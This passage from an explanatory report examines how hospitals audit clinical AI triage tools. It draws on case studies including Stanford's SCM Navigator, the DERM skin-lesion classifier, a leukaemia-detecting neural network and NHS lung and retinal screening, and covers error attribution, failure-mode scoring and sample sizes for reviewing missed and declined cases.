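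Requiring a model to answer by choosing a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate asthma case, three LLMs each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but chose the corresponding letter in only 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts. Two other LLMs were right every time in both formats.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the format from the model's ability, because each format produced a new response, and the advice may have changed too. The reference standard was also open to dispute. For 15 contested answers, a physician chose the level of care they considered appropriate, and only six of those choices fell within the benchmark's accepted range. Some apparent model errors were therefore practice variation between the physician and the benchmark's writers.

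Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three smaller open models in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* to find where the format has its effect. While a model processed the case, its activity reflected the urgency about equally well in both formats, but it did so less well when the model selected a letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model chooses its answer rather than how it reads the case, although the measurements can't exclude other differences. Multiple choice lowered accuracy in one model and raised it in the other two, but one of those gains was small enough to be chance.

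SCM Navigator's Yes-or-No form can cause the same problem. If a written sentence from the hospitalist, such as "borderline, call us if she needs oxygen", would have matched the tool's explanation, the auditor should code the case as a recording mistake and note that the form caused it.

### Whether a criteria gap excuses the tool

The criteria are part of the product, so the term "criteria gap" can wrongly suggest that the software worked. A dialysis patient whom the tool misses is no better off if the LLM followed its instructions. The choice of label can greatly change how safe a tool appears. Wang and colleagues emphasise that LLM error explains only two of the 19 apparent false negatives, but adding the cases they attribute to incomplete criteria brings the total to nine.

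Developers who review their own tool also decide whether a miss counts as a model error, a limitation of the study or a physician's mistake. This matters even when they are honest, because many cases fit more than one description.

The reply to this objection is that the hospital uses the cause to decide what to fix, but counts the harm whatever the cause. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output from an AI system. It also includes correct outputs that the system reached by clearly flawed reasoning, because these point to future errors. Under this definition, missing the dialysis patient was an algorithmic error, and labelling the cause a "criteria gap" means only that the hospital should rewrite the prompt.

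This reply is sound only if the hospital publishes the total. If a report opens with the share of "LLM errors", readers may treat all the other errors as acceptable. The report should begin with the number of patients who received a wrong label and any harm that followed. It should then give the number of wrong labels due to anything the developers control, including the prompt and the choice of documents, followed by the breakdown by cause.

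As with the chart review, the hospital should use an outside reviewer and a second coder. Outsiders can be biased too. Liu and colleagues warn that staff who poorly understand an AI system may blame its design for every error, including those caused by poor input or misuse.

### Formal audit frameworks

Failure mode and effects analysis is a method from engineering for anticipating what could go wrong in a process, whereas disagreement review examines what already has. A team maps the steps of the process and lists the ways each could fail. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it would occur, how severe its effects would be and how likely it is to go undetected. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

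Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, work through an example in which AI helps physicians interpret medical images.

| Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Physician misinterprets the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
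| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The unreliable model ranks highest mainly because Mercolli and colleagues assume that nobody would notice its errors. They argue that a hospital has to assume the worst about a model unless the vendor shares its own risk assessment.

The same scoring would help a hospital decide which cause of disagreement to tackle first. Flags for patients going to intensive care are frequent, but a hospitalist sees each one and can decline it in seconds. A team might score them 9 for frequency, 2 for severity and 1 for lack of detection, giving 9 × 2 × 1 = 18. Missed dialysis patients are rarer but more serious, and hospitalists recorded an answer for only 13% of Negative labels. On Mercolli and colleagues' scale, a failure that staff detect in no more than a fifth of cases scores 10 for lack of detection. The team might therefore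 score missed dialysis patients 4 × 7 × 10 = 280 and address them first, even though they would hardly appear in a count of disagreements.

These scores are expert guesses, and reviewing disagreements can replace some of them with measured frequencies. Liu and colleagues caution that the number helps rank risks but doesn't measure safety, so a hospital shouldn't set a threshold below which it considers a tool safe.

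Mercolli and colleagues also use fault trees, diagrams that trace a harmful outcome back to its possible causes. An "and" gate means that several faults must coincide to cause the harm, and an "or" gate means that any one of them is enough. The dialysis patient with overlooked diabetes is an "and" case, because the tool missed the patient only when two faults coincided. The patient whose kidney disease appeared only in a letter is an "or" case, because either fault alone would have caused the miss. "Or" gates deserve attention first, because nothing else in the process stops the error once one fault occurs.

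The medical algorithmic audit that Liu and colleagues propose covers the whole life of a tool. Auditors first define the tool's intended use and expected benefits. They then map the clinical process and its risks, gather the data and documents, test the tool, decide what to change, and plan the next audit. Disagreement review belongs to the testing stage, where auditors read individual errors and look for features the errors share.

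In an audit of software that detects hip fractures, the overall error rate was 2.5%, but many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints. The auditors then labelled every such case in the data and found that the software got 50% of them wrong. Assigning a cause to each disagreement might not have revealed this pattern, because every case could have received the code "model error". After assigning causes, an auditor should compare the cases under each one, for example by surgical specialty or length of the anaesthesia note, and check any apparent cluster in a larger sample.

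Liu and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audit, because few people have both the clinical and the technical skills. They recommend that developers and users do it jointly, since developers can change the model and users can change how and where the hospital uses it. Stanford is both developer and user, although the underlying LLM comes from OpenAI. It can correct the prompt without waiting for a vendor, but it has no outside customer to question its choice of labels.

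## Finding and reviewing patients the tool missed

Hospitalists can decline a patient whom SCM Navigator wrongly flags, but nothing alerts them to a patient it misses. They recorded no answer for 4,021 of the 4,611 cases the tool labelled Negative. They may have looked at many of these and agreed, but the log doesn't show which.

*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in a Mayo Clinic laboratory that looks for leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. A neural network sorts about a million cells per sample into leukaemia cells and several normal types. Technologists can easily check the cells it labels as leukaemia, but a leukaemia cell it missed could be in any of the normal groups.

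Looking for harm doesn't reliably find missed patients either. A surgical patient who needed a hospitalist may recover without one, or may fall ill after going home and go to another hospital. Wang and colleagues report no patient safety events associated with SCM Navigator in six months, but they don't describe a search for complications among the patients it labelled Negative, so this is weak evidence that the tool made no serious misses.

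### Four ways to look

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrides | Missed patients whom a clinician notices and records during normal work | Cases that nobody opened | Almost none |
| Second reads of a random sample | How common missed patients are | Most individual missed patients | A fixed number of charts |
| Searches for later events | Missed patients who had a complication, a late referral or a return visit | Patients who came to no recorded harm or went elsewhere | A database query and a review of each match |
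| Second reads of every unflagged case | Nearly all the missed patients a second reader can recognise | Errors that the tool and the reader share | Much of the work the tool should save |

With fairly little effort, Stanford could search its billing records for every Negative patient whom the co-management team later treated. It could also search for unplanned transfers to intensive care. Reviewers would still need to check the chart for each match, using only the information available at triage.

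Reading every case shows what methods that review fewer cases can overlook. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three specialists each read 6,904 retinal photographs without seeing an AI's output. The researchers then simulated a service in which specialists read only the images the AI flagged. For diabetic retinopathy, the specialists had to read only 7% or 8% of the images, but their average sensitivity fell from 0.917 to 0.884.

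The published figures imply that all three specialists saw diabetic retinopathy in 417 images and that the AI missed 15 (3.6%) of them. Its developers had used separate data to choose a threshold intended to catch 99% of cases. In routine use, nobody would have read those 15 images, so the shortfall could have gone unnoticed.

### SCM Navigator's 19 apparent false negatives

Stanford relied on overrides to find patients the tool may have missed. Hospitalists answered Yes for 19 of the 590 Negative cases they responded to, and Wang and colleagues reviewed all 19 charts.

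| Cause | Cases | What the reviewers found | Should the tool have flagged the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria gap | 7 | A reason for co-management that the criteria omit, such as active substance use | Yes |
| Outside physician group | 3 | The tool had correctly excluded the patient, and the hospitalist may not have seen the label | No |
| Probable misclick | 3 | The patient met no known criterion | Probably not |
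| Later complication | 2 | For example, low blood pressure after the operation that required drugs to raise it | No |
| Incomplete anaesthesia note | 2 | The note left out important conditions | Yes, but it lacked the information |
| Model error | 2 | The note clearly documented a qualifying condition | Yes |

On this reading, the tool missed 11 patients who needed the service at the time of triage. The criteria caused seven of these misses, so rewriting the criteria would probably help more than replacing the LLM.

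Wang and colleagues estimate that the tool was right in at least eight of the 19 cases, or 42%. They say they added physician errors, patients of the outside group and selection errors. But they give the outside-group patients as their example of physician error, and their table contains only three of these patients and three probable misclicks, for a total of six cases, or 32%. Adding the two patients with later complications would bring the total to eight. This is defensible because those patients didn't need the service at triage, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the figure this way.

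The three probable misclicks are also uncertain. The reviewers said they suspected misclicks because the patients met no known criteria, but a criteria gap would also involve a patient who meets no criteria and whom a physician wants to see. Only the hospitalist could say which it was. If all three answers were deliberate, there could be as many as ten criteria gaps. A hospitalist could also have accidentally clicked No for a missed patient. That would have produced an agreement, and nobody reviewed the 571 agreements on Negative cases.

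At least one of the later complications arose after surgery, so the hospitalist must have entered or changed that answer after the operation. An auditor should set such cases aside before measuring the tool's accuracy.

Model error accounts for 2 of the 19 cases (11%). With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 33%, so the LLM could be causing as many as a third of the apparent misses.

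Even this interval is valid only if the 19 patients, whom hospitalists noticed, resemble all the patients the tool missed. A hospitalist who knows a patient uses drugs may spot that omission at once, but a busy reader can easily miss a diagnosis deep in a note, just as the LLM did. Overrides may therefore undercount model errors in particular.

### DERM: a second read of every discharge

The best documented example of a service that checked every unflagged case is in skin cancer. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics, classifies magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. English GPs refer patients with suspicious lesions to an urgent pathway. NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and technologies, reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that only about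 6% of these referrals turn out to be cancer.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes how hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk used DERM between July 2021 and October 2022. DERM gave each lesion the most serious diagnosis that crossed its threshold, even if a harmless one was more likely. If it classified all of a patient's lesions as benign, it marked the patient for discharge from the urgent pathway. Within 48 hours, a consultant dermatologist checked the photographs and clinical information and upheld or overturned the decision. A hospital dermatologist then reviewed every overturned case.

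The company replaced version A of the software with version B in April 2022.

| Version and hospital | Marked for discharge | Overturned by second reader | Discharged by hospital dermatologist after all | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 197 | 11 |
| A, West Suffolk | 168 | 81 (48%) | 9 | 1 |
| B, Birmingham | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 232 | 0 |
| B, West Suffolk | 297 | 146 (49%) | 38 | 0 |
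| Total | 3,344 | 1,317 (39%) | 476 | 12 |

The second readers overturned 1,317 of DERM's discharges, and 12 of those patients had cancer, about one in 110. Counting every override as a missed patient would have greatly overstated how many patients DERM missed. Hospital dermatologists discharged more than a third of the patients the second readers sent them.

All 12 cancers came from version A, where they made up 2.1% of the overturned cases. Thomas and colleagues give 1.2% in their discussion, but that is the rate for West Suffolk alone. The difference between the versions is very unlikely to be due to chance. But version B's patients were more recent, and the case counts include some patients still waiting for a final diagnosis.

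The tool can also miss lesions that are not cancer but still need referral. In a separate analysis of individual lesions, version B called 123 of 1,018 lesions benign when DERM should have referred them based on their final diagnosis. These were precancerous or atypical lesions, since version B referred every confirmed cancer. Version A made this mistake less often, in 134 of 2,117 lesions, but some of those 134 were cancers. Some of the second readers' overrides were therefore probably right even though the patient did not have cancer. A hospital needs to decide what counts as a miss before it begins its review, or a new version can look better because it makes a different kind of error.

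#### Return visits and the root-cause panel

Thomas and colleagues also searched for patients who left the pathway and came back with a cancer in the same lesion. They counted a return within six months as a miss and found none among the lesions that versions A and B had assessed. This result applies to DERM and the second reader together, because the second reader had already caught the 12 cancers. It also depends on patients returning to the same service, and six months is short for a slow-growing cancer. Before July 2021, four lesions came through the Birmingham pathway twice before a biopsy confirmed cancer, and only one returned within six months.

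Each confirmed miss went to a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert. They read the biopsy report, looked at the images and assigned one or more contributing factors:

- the lesion was unsuitable for DERM, or there was another technical problem;
- the cancer had an unusual appearance;
- the AI had performed poorly.

For a return visit, the panel also judged whether the cancer was probably present at the first visit or had developed since, which serves the same purpose as an information cut-off. Thomas and colleagues recommend keeping all confirmed misses in a register and looking for common themes.

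The paper gives the panel's reasoning for two melanomas that version A called benign. Both lay beneath the skin and caused no change on the surface, so the panel concluded that staff should not have sent them to DERM. In an audit by cause, these are process problems that a better check before photography might prevent. The label "unusual appearance" is less useful because it can make an error sound unavoidable. Missing an unusual-looking cancer is still a model error if the image was suitable and showed the signs. The paper doesn't report how many cases received each label.

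The second readers worked with Skin Analytics, company staff were among the authors, and the data came from the company's own monitoring programme. The second readers overturned 39% of discharges, which suggests that they weren't simply approving the product's decisions. But the paper concludes that its results justify removing the second read. Because that change would make the product more attractive to hospitals, someone independent should judge whether it is justified.

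#### Later evidence and current use

NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group, has since independently examined the second read at four sites in its *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, commissioned by the UK health department. Second readers overturned 754 discharges, or 36%, and hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients. The second read found seven cancers, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas, a common type that rarely spreads. The evaluators found no wrongly discharged patients among those who returned within six months.

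These figures imply about 2,100 second reads. At NICE's listed £17 each, the service would spend roughly £5,000 for every extra cancer it found, excluding the hospital reviews that followed. NIHR ARC KSS estimate that DERM returns £1.70 for every pound spent in hospital pathways, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read. Some staff nevertheless told the evaluators they would not want to remove the second read yet.

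Dermatologists at an NHS trust in north-west England were more cautious, concluding that it may be premature to abandon human review. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the first three months of DERM at their trust, from November 2024. Human reviewers checked 311 cases for which the AI had suggested a diagnosis, and sent 80 patients to a clinic. Four of these had cancers that DERM had classified as benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas. That is 1.3% of the 311, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3.3%.

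They also found three cancers, including an invasive melanoma, among lesions that DERM had labelled as probable actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. Their trust sends patients with that label to a clinic, so the error did no harm there, but it could have caused a serious delay at a trust that gives them low priority.

The argument for removing the second read is that dermatologists miss cancers too. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, cites a 2024 white paper in which dermatologists who saw patients in person were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma. DERM was right 99.8% of the time at a similar rate of disease. Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, reviewed the published studies and put DERM's sensitivity for any skin cancer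 at 96.1%. They expect DERM to miss a small number of cancers if used alone, and say its value will remain uncertain without better comparisons against current care.

Policy has moved towards using DERM without a clinician checking its decisions. In May 2025, NICE recommended using it for three years while the NHS gathers more evidence, with regular monitoring of its performance. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to stop the second reads once they have confidence in the local service. According to Stanciuc, all 18 NHS trusts in South East England are introducing DERM from autumn 2026, where it can discharge patients without a dermatologist seeing them.

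NHS England recommends keeping the second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years. Thomas and colleagues had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions from patients with the two darkest skin types, and just one was an invasive cancer, which is too few to estimate DERM's sensitivity for these patients. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* reports that its system redirects about 2% to 4% of patients to a clinician for this reason.

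Removing the second read also removes the main source of information about missed cancers. The hospital then has to rely on patients coming back, which will be even harder outside hospitals. Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that a version for ordinary smartphones had received European certification for use without a clinician's review, including in pharmacies. A sensible compromise would be to keep checking a random sample of discharges instead of all of them.

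### How many unflagged cases to sample

The size of the sample depends on how accurate the hospital needs the unflagged group to be. Suppose 5% of a tool's Negative labels are wrong. The probability that 59 randomly chosen Negative cases include no errors is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. If a hospital reads 59 such cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the Negative labels are correct.

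Allowing one error requires 93 cases. The probability of finding either no errors or one is then

0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92

which is just under 5%. The same calculation gives the sample sizes for stricter standards.

| Share of Negatives that must be correct | Sample if no errors allowed | Sample if one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 947 |

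A 95% standard is undemanding. It would allow SCM Navigator to miss about 230 patients among the 4,611 Negatives. For DERM, it would be almost meaningless, because discharging every urgent referral without review would be correct about 94% of the time.

The hospital must choose the number of permitted errors before it starts. If it instead reads 59 charts and extends the sample to 93 whenever it finds one error, a tool with 5% of its Negatives wrong would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

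A tool that meets the standard can also fail the check if the sample is small. At Stanford, 11 of the 590 answered Negatives (1.9%) were missed patients, so more than 98% of the labels were correct. If 1.9% were the true error rate, a sample of 93 would contain two or more errors, and the tool would fail, about half the time. A sample of 208 with up to five errors allowed supports the same 95% standard, and a tool with a 1.9% error rate would pass it about 80% of the time. Stanford could review a sample that size by reading eight charts a week for six months.

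These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only four in five misses, the hospital needs to review 74 charts without finding a miss, instead of 59. Charts with too little information to judge should count as errors, or at least appear separately in the results, because replacing them with easier charts would make the tool look better.

The sample must come from all unflagged cases, including those that no clinician answered. It also helps to sample separately from groups where the tool might fail in different ways. SCM Navigator's Negatives include both patients the scheduling screen excluded and patients the LLM assessed, and a wrong exclusion points to bad scheduling data rather than a misread note. Patients for whom the LLM reported insufficient documentation are also worth sampling separately.

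### A leukaemia laboratory and a lung-screening programme

Seheult and colleagues used this kind of sampling after their laboratory introduced its neural network. Each month, senior staff who had not worked on the original cases rechecked 14 randomly chosen samples that the laboratory had reported as free of leukaemia. They found one error in the 84 samples they rechecked over six months. The laboratory had decided beforehand to accept no more than one error, and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative reports were correct.

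The sample of 84 is smaller than the 93 cases the table above requires when one error is allowed, because the table assumes a very large pool of cases. The laboratory expected only about 444 negatives in six months, so reading 84 covers almost a fifth of them and leaves fewer unread cases that could contain errors. Seheult and colleagues accounted for this by using the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing cases from a pool of known size without putting them back.

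Their calculation is correct. For fewer than 95% of 444 reports to be correct, at least 23 would have to be wrong. If 23 were wrong, a random sample of 84 would contain no more than one of them 4.7% of the time. The published error rates suggest the actual number of negatives was close to the plan, at roughly 400 to 440. If the workload doubled and the laboratory still checked 84, that probability would rise to 6.0%, and the laboratory could no longer claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the reports were correct. A hospital that can't predict how many negatives it will have can avoid this problem by checking 93 reports.

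The claim covers the neural network and the technologists together. Technologists corrected the network's output before the laboratory reported each result, and in doing so found 13 positive cases that the network had missed. The 84 rechecks therefore provide little evidence of how the network would perform alone.

In the single error, the abnormal cells lacked CD5, a marker normally present in this type of leukaemia. Five of the 13 cases that technologists had caught also lacked it. The laboratory had trained the network on typical cases, and both checks suggested that it was weaker on atypical ones like these.

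Babar, Selby and colleagues (2026) describe second reads on a much larger scale in *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*. Their company, the HLH Imaging Group, writes the reports for about 85% of the NHS's lung-screening scans in England, and its radiologists have AI software that looks for lung nodules. A patient with a negative scan normally waits 24 months for the next one, so a missed cancer would have time to grow. The company randomly selects 5% of negative reports from each site and each radiologist and assigns them to other radiologists for a second read.

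The second reader sees the first report, which risks anchoring, and grades it as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. Anything less than satisfactory goes to a panel of experienced radiologists, who grade the case without seeing the second reader's opinion or one another's. The panel protects radiologists from unfair criticism, but it can't catch cancers that the second reader also missed, because those cases never reach it.

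Babar and colleagues chose 5% because an earlier trial in Yorkshire had used it and because it added little work. In that trial, reviewers judged only 1% of randomly selected negative scans unsatisfactory. Errors look much more common when reviewers start from later events. In the NELSON trial of lung screening, reviewers examined the previous scans of patients whose cancer appeared between screening rounds, and attributed half of these cancers to errors in detecting or interpreting something visible.

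The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The random sample measures how often negative reports are wrong, while the later search covers only the few patients who developed cancer and measures how many of those cancers a radiologist could have caught. Reviewers in the later search also knew there was a cancer to find, which probably raised the figure. A programme needs both methods because a random sample of ordinary size would contain hardly any cancers to learn from.

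Reviewing a fixed percentage of cases controls the workload, but reviewers' confidence in the result depends on the number of cases they read. HLH reports more than 40,000 scans a month, so a 5% sample can include well over a thousand. A radiologist who reports the minimum of 125 scans a quarter would have six reviewed at most. Even if reviewers found no errors in those six, the radiologist's error rate could be almost 40%, so the sample would be too small to tell whether cancers were being missed. A small clinic that applied the 5% rule to 200 unflagged patients would review ten charts, but it needs more than 50 to support even the 95% standard.

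## Reviewing patients the tool flagged and the clinician declined

Declined flags are easier to find than missed patients, because a clinician has looked at each one and recorded a No. Stanford has 203 declined flags, compared with 19 apparent false negatives. However, it is difficult to work out what each No means.

An auditor can't assume either side is usually right. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, software findings differed from radiologists' reports on 546 of 650 scans, and a chest radiologist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two. In a Spanish eye-screening programme, an ophthalmologist sided with the software on 93% of the declined flags sampled.

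### What a declined flag can mean

A declined flag can mean one of four things, and three questions help to tell them apart.

| Meaning | Example | Does the patient meet the criteria? | Does the patient need the service? | Can the service see the patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag | The LLM mistakes a relative's stroke for the patient's own | Usually no | No | Either |
| Correct flag that the clinician missed | The hospitalist overlooks atrial fibrillation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
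| Qualifying patient who can't receive the service | A patient with heart failure is going to intensive care | Yes | Yes | No |
| Borderline case | The patient has mild hypertension and little else | Yes or unclear | Reviewers differ | Yes |

A flag can be wrong even when the patient meets the criteria, because the criteria themselves may be too broad.

Flagged patients can go without follow-up for reasons unrelated to whether the flag was correct. *Identifying oncology clinical trial candidates using artificial intelligence predictions of treatment change* (Kehl, Mazor and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of software at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston that looked for patients who might join early trials of cancer drugs. The software flagged 525 patients, and a nurse contacted the oncologists of 74. Common reasons for not making contact were that the patient had already decided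 to continue the current treatment (21%), the trial had no places (14%) or the patient was ineligible (12%). A full trial is not evidence that the flag was wrong, but a patient's ineligibility suggests that it was. The patients who stayed on their current treatment are harder to classify, because the software was meant to predict a change in treatment.

How reviewers handle borderline cases can decide the result of an audit. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that assesses readings from patients monitored at home. In 17 cases, the agent rated the reading at least two levels more urgent than most of the clinicians did. Two experts reviewed these cases separately. One judged two to be true over-triage, and the other judged one. After discussion, they classed 11 as justified, six as debatable and none as over-triage. The paper concludes that none of the 17 was a genuine error,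 but the six debatable cases don't support such a firm conclusion.

### Sampling by stated reason and later course

A hospital that can't review every declined flag should group them by what the clinician's decision to decline probably means, then draw a random sample from each group. The obvious first division is by the clinician's stated reason. The auditor can then divide the flags declined on clinical grounds by whether the service later saw the patient.

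| Group at Stanford | Declined flags | How to review them |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient complexity, later seen | Part of 76 | Blinded chart review of a random sample |
| Insufficient complexity, never seen | The rest of the 76 | Blinded chart review of a random sample |
| Operational reason | 73 | Check bed and scheduling records for all; read a few charts |
| No itemised reason | 54 | Ask the hospitalist within days; otherwise review a random sample |

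Dividing the flags by the patients' later course guarantees enough cases of both kinds. If the service later saw only a few of the 76, a simple random sample might include almost none of them. But the combined sample no longer has the same mix as the full set, so the auditor has to record how many flags each group contains.

The auditor should still read a few charts from the operational group, because a clinician can give a true reason for declining and still have missed something. For example, a hospitalist might correctly write that a patient belongs to another service without having noticed the patient's heart failure.

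### Stanford's 30 reviewed cases

Wang and colleagues selected 15 patients who were later seen and 15 who were never seen, all from the 76 flags that hospitalists had declined for insufficient complexity. They describe the selection as random in their abstract but as purposive, or deliberate, in their methods section. Both may be true if they chose the two groups deliberately and then picked patients at random within each.

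| Reviewers' explanation | Later seen | Never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Physician error | 6 | 6 |
| Physician practice style | 5 | 9 |
| Service already following the patient | 2 | 0 |
| Another service in charge | 1 | 0 |
| Patient going to intensive care | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the six physician errors among patients who were later seen to overlooked conditions such as atrial fibrillation or diabetes requiring insulin. Six of the patients who were never seen clearly met the criteria, including one taking a biologic drug for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The other nine were borderline. They might have benefited from co-management, but the hospitalist considered them unlikely to deteriorate, and some surgical teams are comfortable managing such patients alone.

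All 15 patients who were later seen came from the "insufficient complexity" group, but the explanations for four of them have nothing to do with complexity. For example, the hospitalist had correctly expected one patient to go to intensive care. Either these hospitalists gave an incomplete reason or someone miscoded their comments. The 76 may therefore include quite a few operational refusals.

#### What 6 out of 15 can support

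Among patients whom hospitalists declined as not complex enough and the service never saw, 6 of 15 (40%) clearly met the criteria. With so few cases, the true share could be as low as about 16% or as high as about 68% (exact 95% confidence interval).

The 40% figure can't be applied to all 203 declined flags, because Wang and colleagues sampled from only 76 of them. Hospitalists declined at least 73 of the other 127 for an operational reason, and nobody knows why they declined the remaining 54. Taking 40% of 203 would give 81 wrongly declined patients, which is more than the 76 in the group sampled.

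Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 76 patients the service later saw, so some estimates are impossible even for these patients. Physician error accounts for 6 of 15 patients in both the later-seen and never-seen groups, so the best estimate of its overall share is 40%, regardless of the groups' sizes. But practice style accounts for 33% of the patients later seen and 60% of those never seen, so its overall share could be anywhere between 33% and 60%.

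The result also depends on what counts as a correct flag. The tool is instructed to rate diabetes or hypertension alone as Affirmative, and Wang and colleagues describe the whole "insufficient complexity" group as patients who met some criteria. The tool may have been right about all 15 patients the service never saw if meeting the written criteria is enough, but the reviewers' findings support only six if the patient must clearly need a hospitalist.

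#### Five cases with two explanations

Among the patients later seen, Wang and colleagues attribute five cases to practice style, but elsewhere they attribute the same five to complexity that emerged after triage. The example in their table shows how both labels could seem to fit. An older patient with hypertension, high cholesterol and prediabetes met the criteria, but the hospitalist chose not to see them. The patient later needed oxygen, and the surgical team asked for a consultation. At triage, the chart showed the hypertension but not the need for oxygen.

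The tool's score depends on how reviewers label five of the 15 cases. If those five reflect practice style, the flag was correct or at least defensible in 11 cases. If the patients became complex only later, the six oversights are the only cases that clearly count in the tool's favour.

### Why a later consultation does not prove the flag right

Pandya and colleagues note that the service later saw many of the patients whom physicians had first declined, and suggest that some apparent false positives may have been correct flags. Some probably were, but the reviewers found an overlooked condition in only 6 of these 15 charts.

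The service may see a declined patient later for reasons that did not exist at triage, such as a complication or a move from intensive care to a ward where the service works. If the patient moved, the tool was right about the medical need but wrong about when the service could help. Surgical teams also differ in how readily they ask for advice, and a surgeon who can see the tool's flag in the chart may ask because of it.

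Hindsight bias makes cases where a clinician dismissed the tool's flag look clearer than they were, including when the patient is later diagnosed with cancer. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of software that prioritises chest X-rays, experts carried out 26,505 reviews of disagreements between the software and the person reading the X-ray. According to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, some patients were found to have cancer after a reader had dismissed a positive AI finding. But the investigators knew of only a few cases where the review found a definite error by the reader, and they call for closer study of the rest.

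Of the 15 patients the service never saw, six clearly met the criteria, so the lack of a consultation is equally weak evidence that the flag was wrong.

Later consultations are more informative when compared across many patients. A hospital could compare two groups of patients whom hospitalists declined, those the tool had flagged and those it had labelled Negative. If the service later saw 12% of the first group and 2% of the second, the flags would be identifying patients at higher risk, even though no single consultation proves that a flag was right. Stanford could make this comparison with the same billing records it would use to look for missed patients.

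### Retinal screening in Navarre

At the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain, four GPs examine retinal photographs of people with type 2 diabetes and decide whom to refer to an ophthalmologist. Since July 2020, the GPs have seen a recommendation from NaIA-RD, the hospital's custom-made AI tool, before they look at the photographs. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GPs accepted 98% of the tool's recommendations not to refer but only 49% of its recommendations to refer. The published totals imply that the GPs declined roughly 3,000 referral recommendations by the end of 2023.

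An ophthalmologist graded 328 of these cases blind and judged 306 of them (93%) referable. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the GPs were right to contradict the tool in only 7% of cases.

The 328 cases came only from 2020 and 2021, and only from cases where the GP had found mild retinopathy, so they were not a random sample of the 3,000. The programme's rules require a referral only when the disease is worse than mild, so the dispute was about whether the disease was severe enough to refer. Pinto and colleagues chose these cases because they considered them the most difficult and meaningful. The 93% may not hold for cases where the GP saw no disease.

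Those two years were also unusual because the share of cases that the tool rated ungradable rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, and the GPs began looking for disease in photographs they would previously have rejected as too poor. The programme also refers patients with ungradable photographs, so some of the 306 may have needed a referral for image quality rather than disease.

Differences between the GPs give separate evidence that many refusals were wrong.

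| GP | Cases screened | Tool's referrals accepted | Cases referred | Cases leading to an eye examination in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 87% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

The GPs screened random cases from the same population, so differences between patients are unlikely to explain these results. About 60% of GP 1's referrals led to an examination, compared with 46% of GP 3's, so GP 1 referred fewer patients unnecessarily. But GP 1 found far fewer patients who needed an examination. If GP 1's cases had led to examinations as often as GP 3's, about 1,000 more patients would have had one. This figure is rough because the GPs may have screened in different years, but differences like this are why an auditor should break down declined flags by clinician.

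Pinto and colleagues also reviewed all 180 cases that a GP had referred against the tool's advice. Ophthalmologists had found no retinopathy in 150 of them, mild disease in 12 and moderate disease in two. They had graded one as severe, but a second look found no signs of disease, and Pinto and colleagues attribute the grade to a data error. With the 29 cases reported as ungradable, the published categories add up to 194 rather than 180. The mistake is most likely in the ungradable count, which doesn't match its own percentage.

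Most of the apparent misses were therefore not missed retinopathy. However, in all 180 cases a GP disagreed after seeing the tool's recommendation not to refer, so these cases can't show how many patients the GPs and the tool both missed.

### Two reviews of one tool at Dana-Farber

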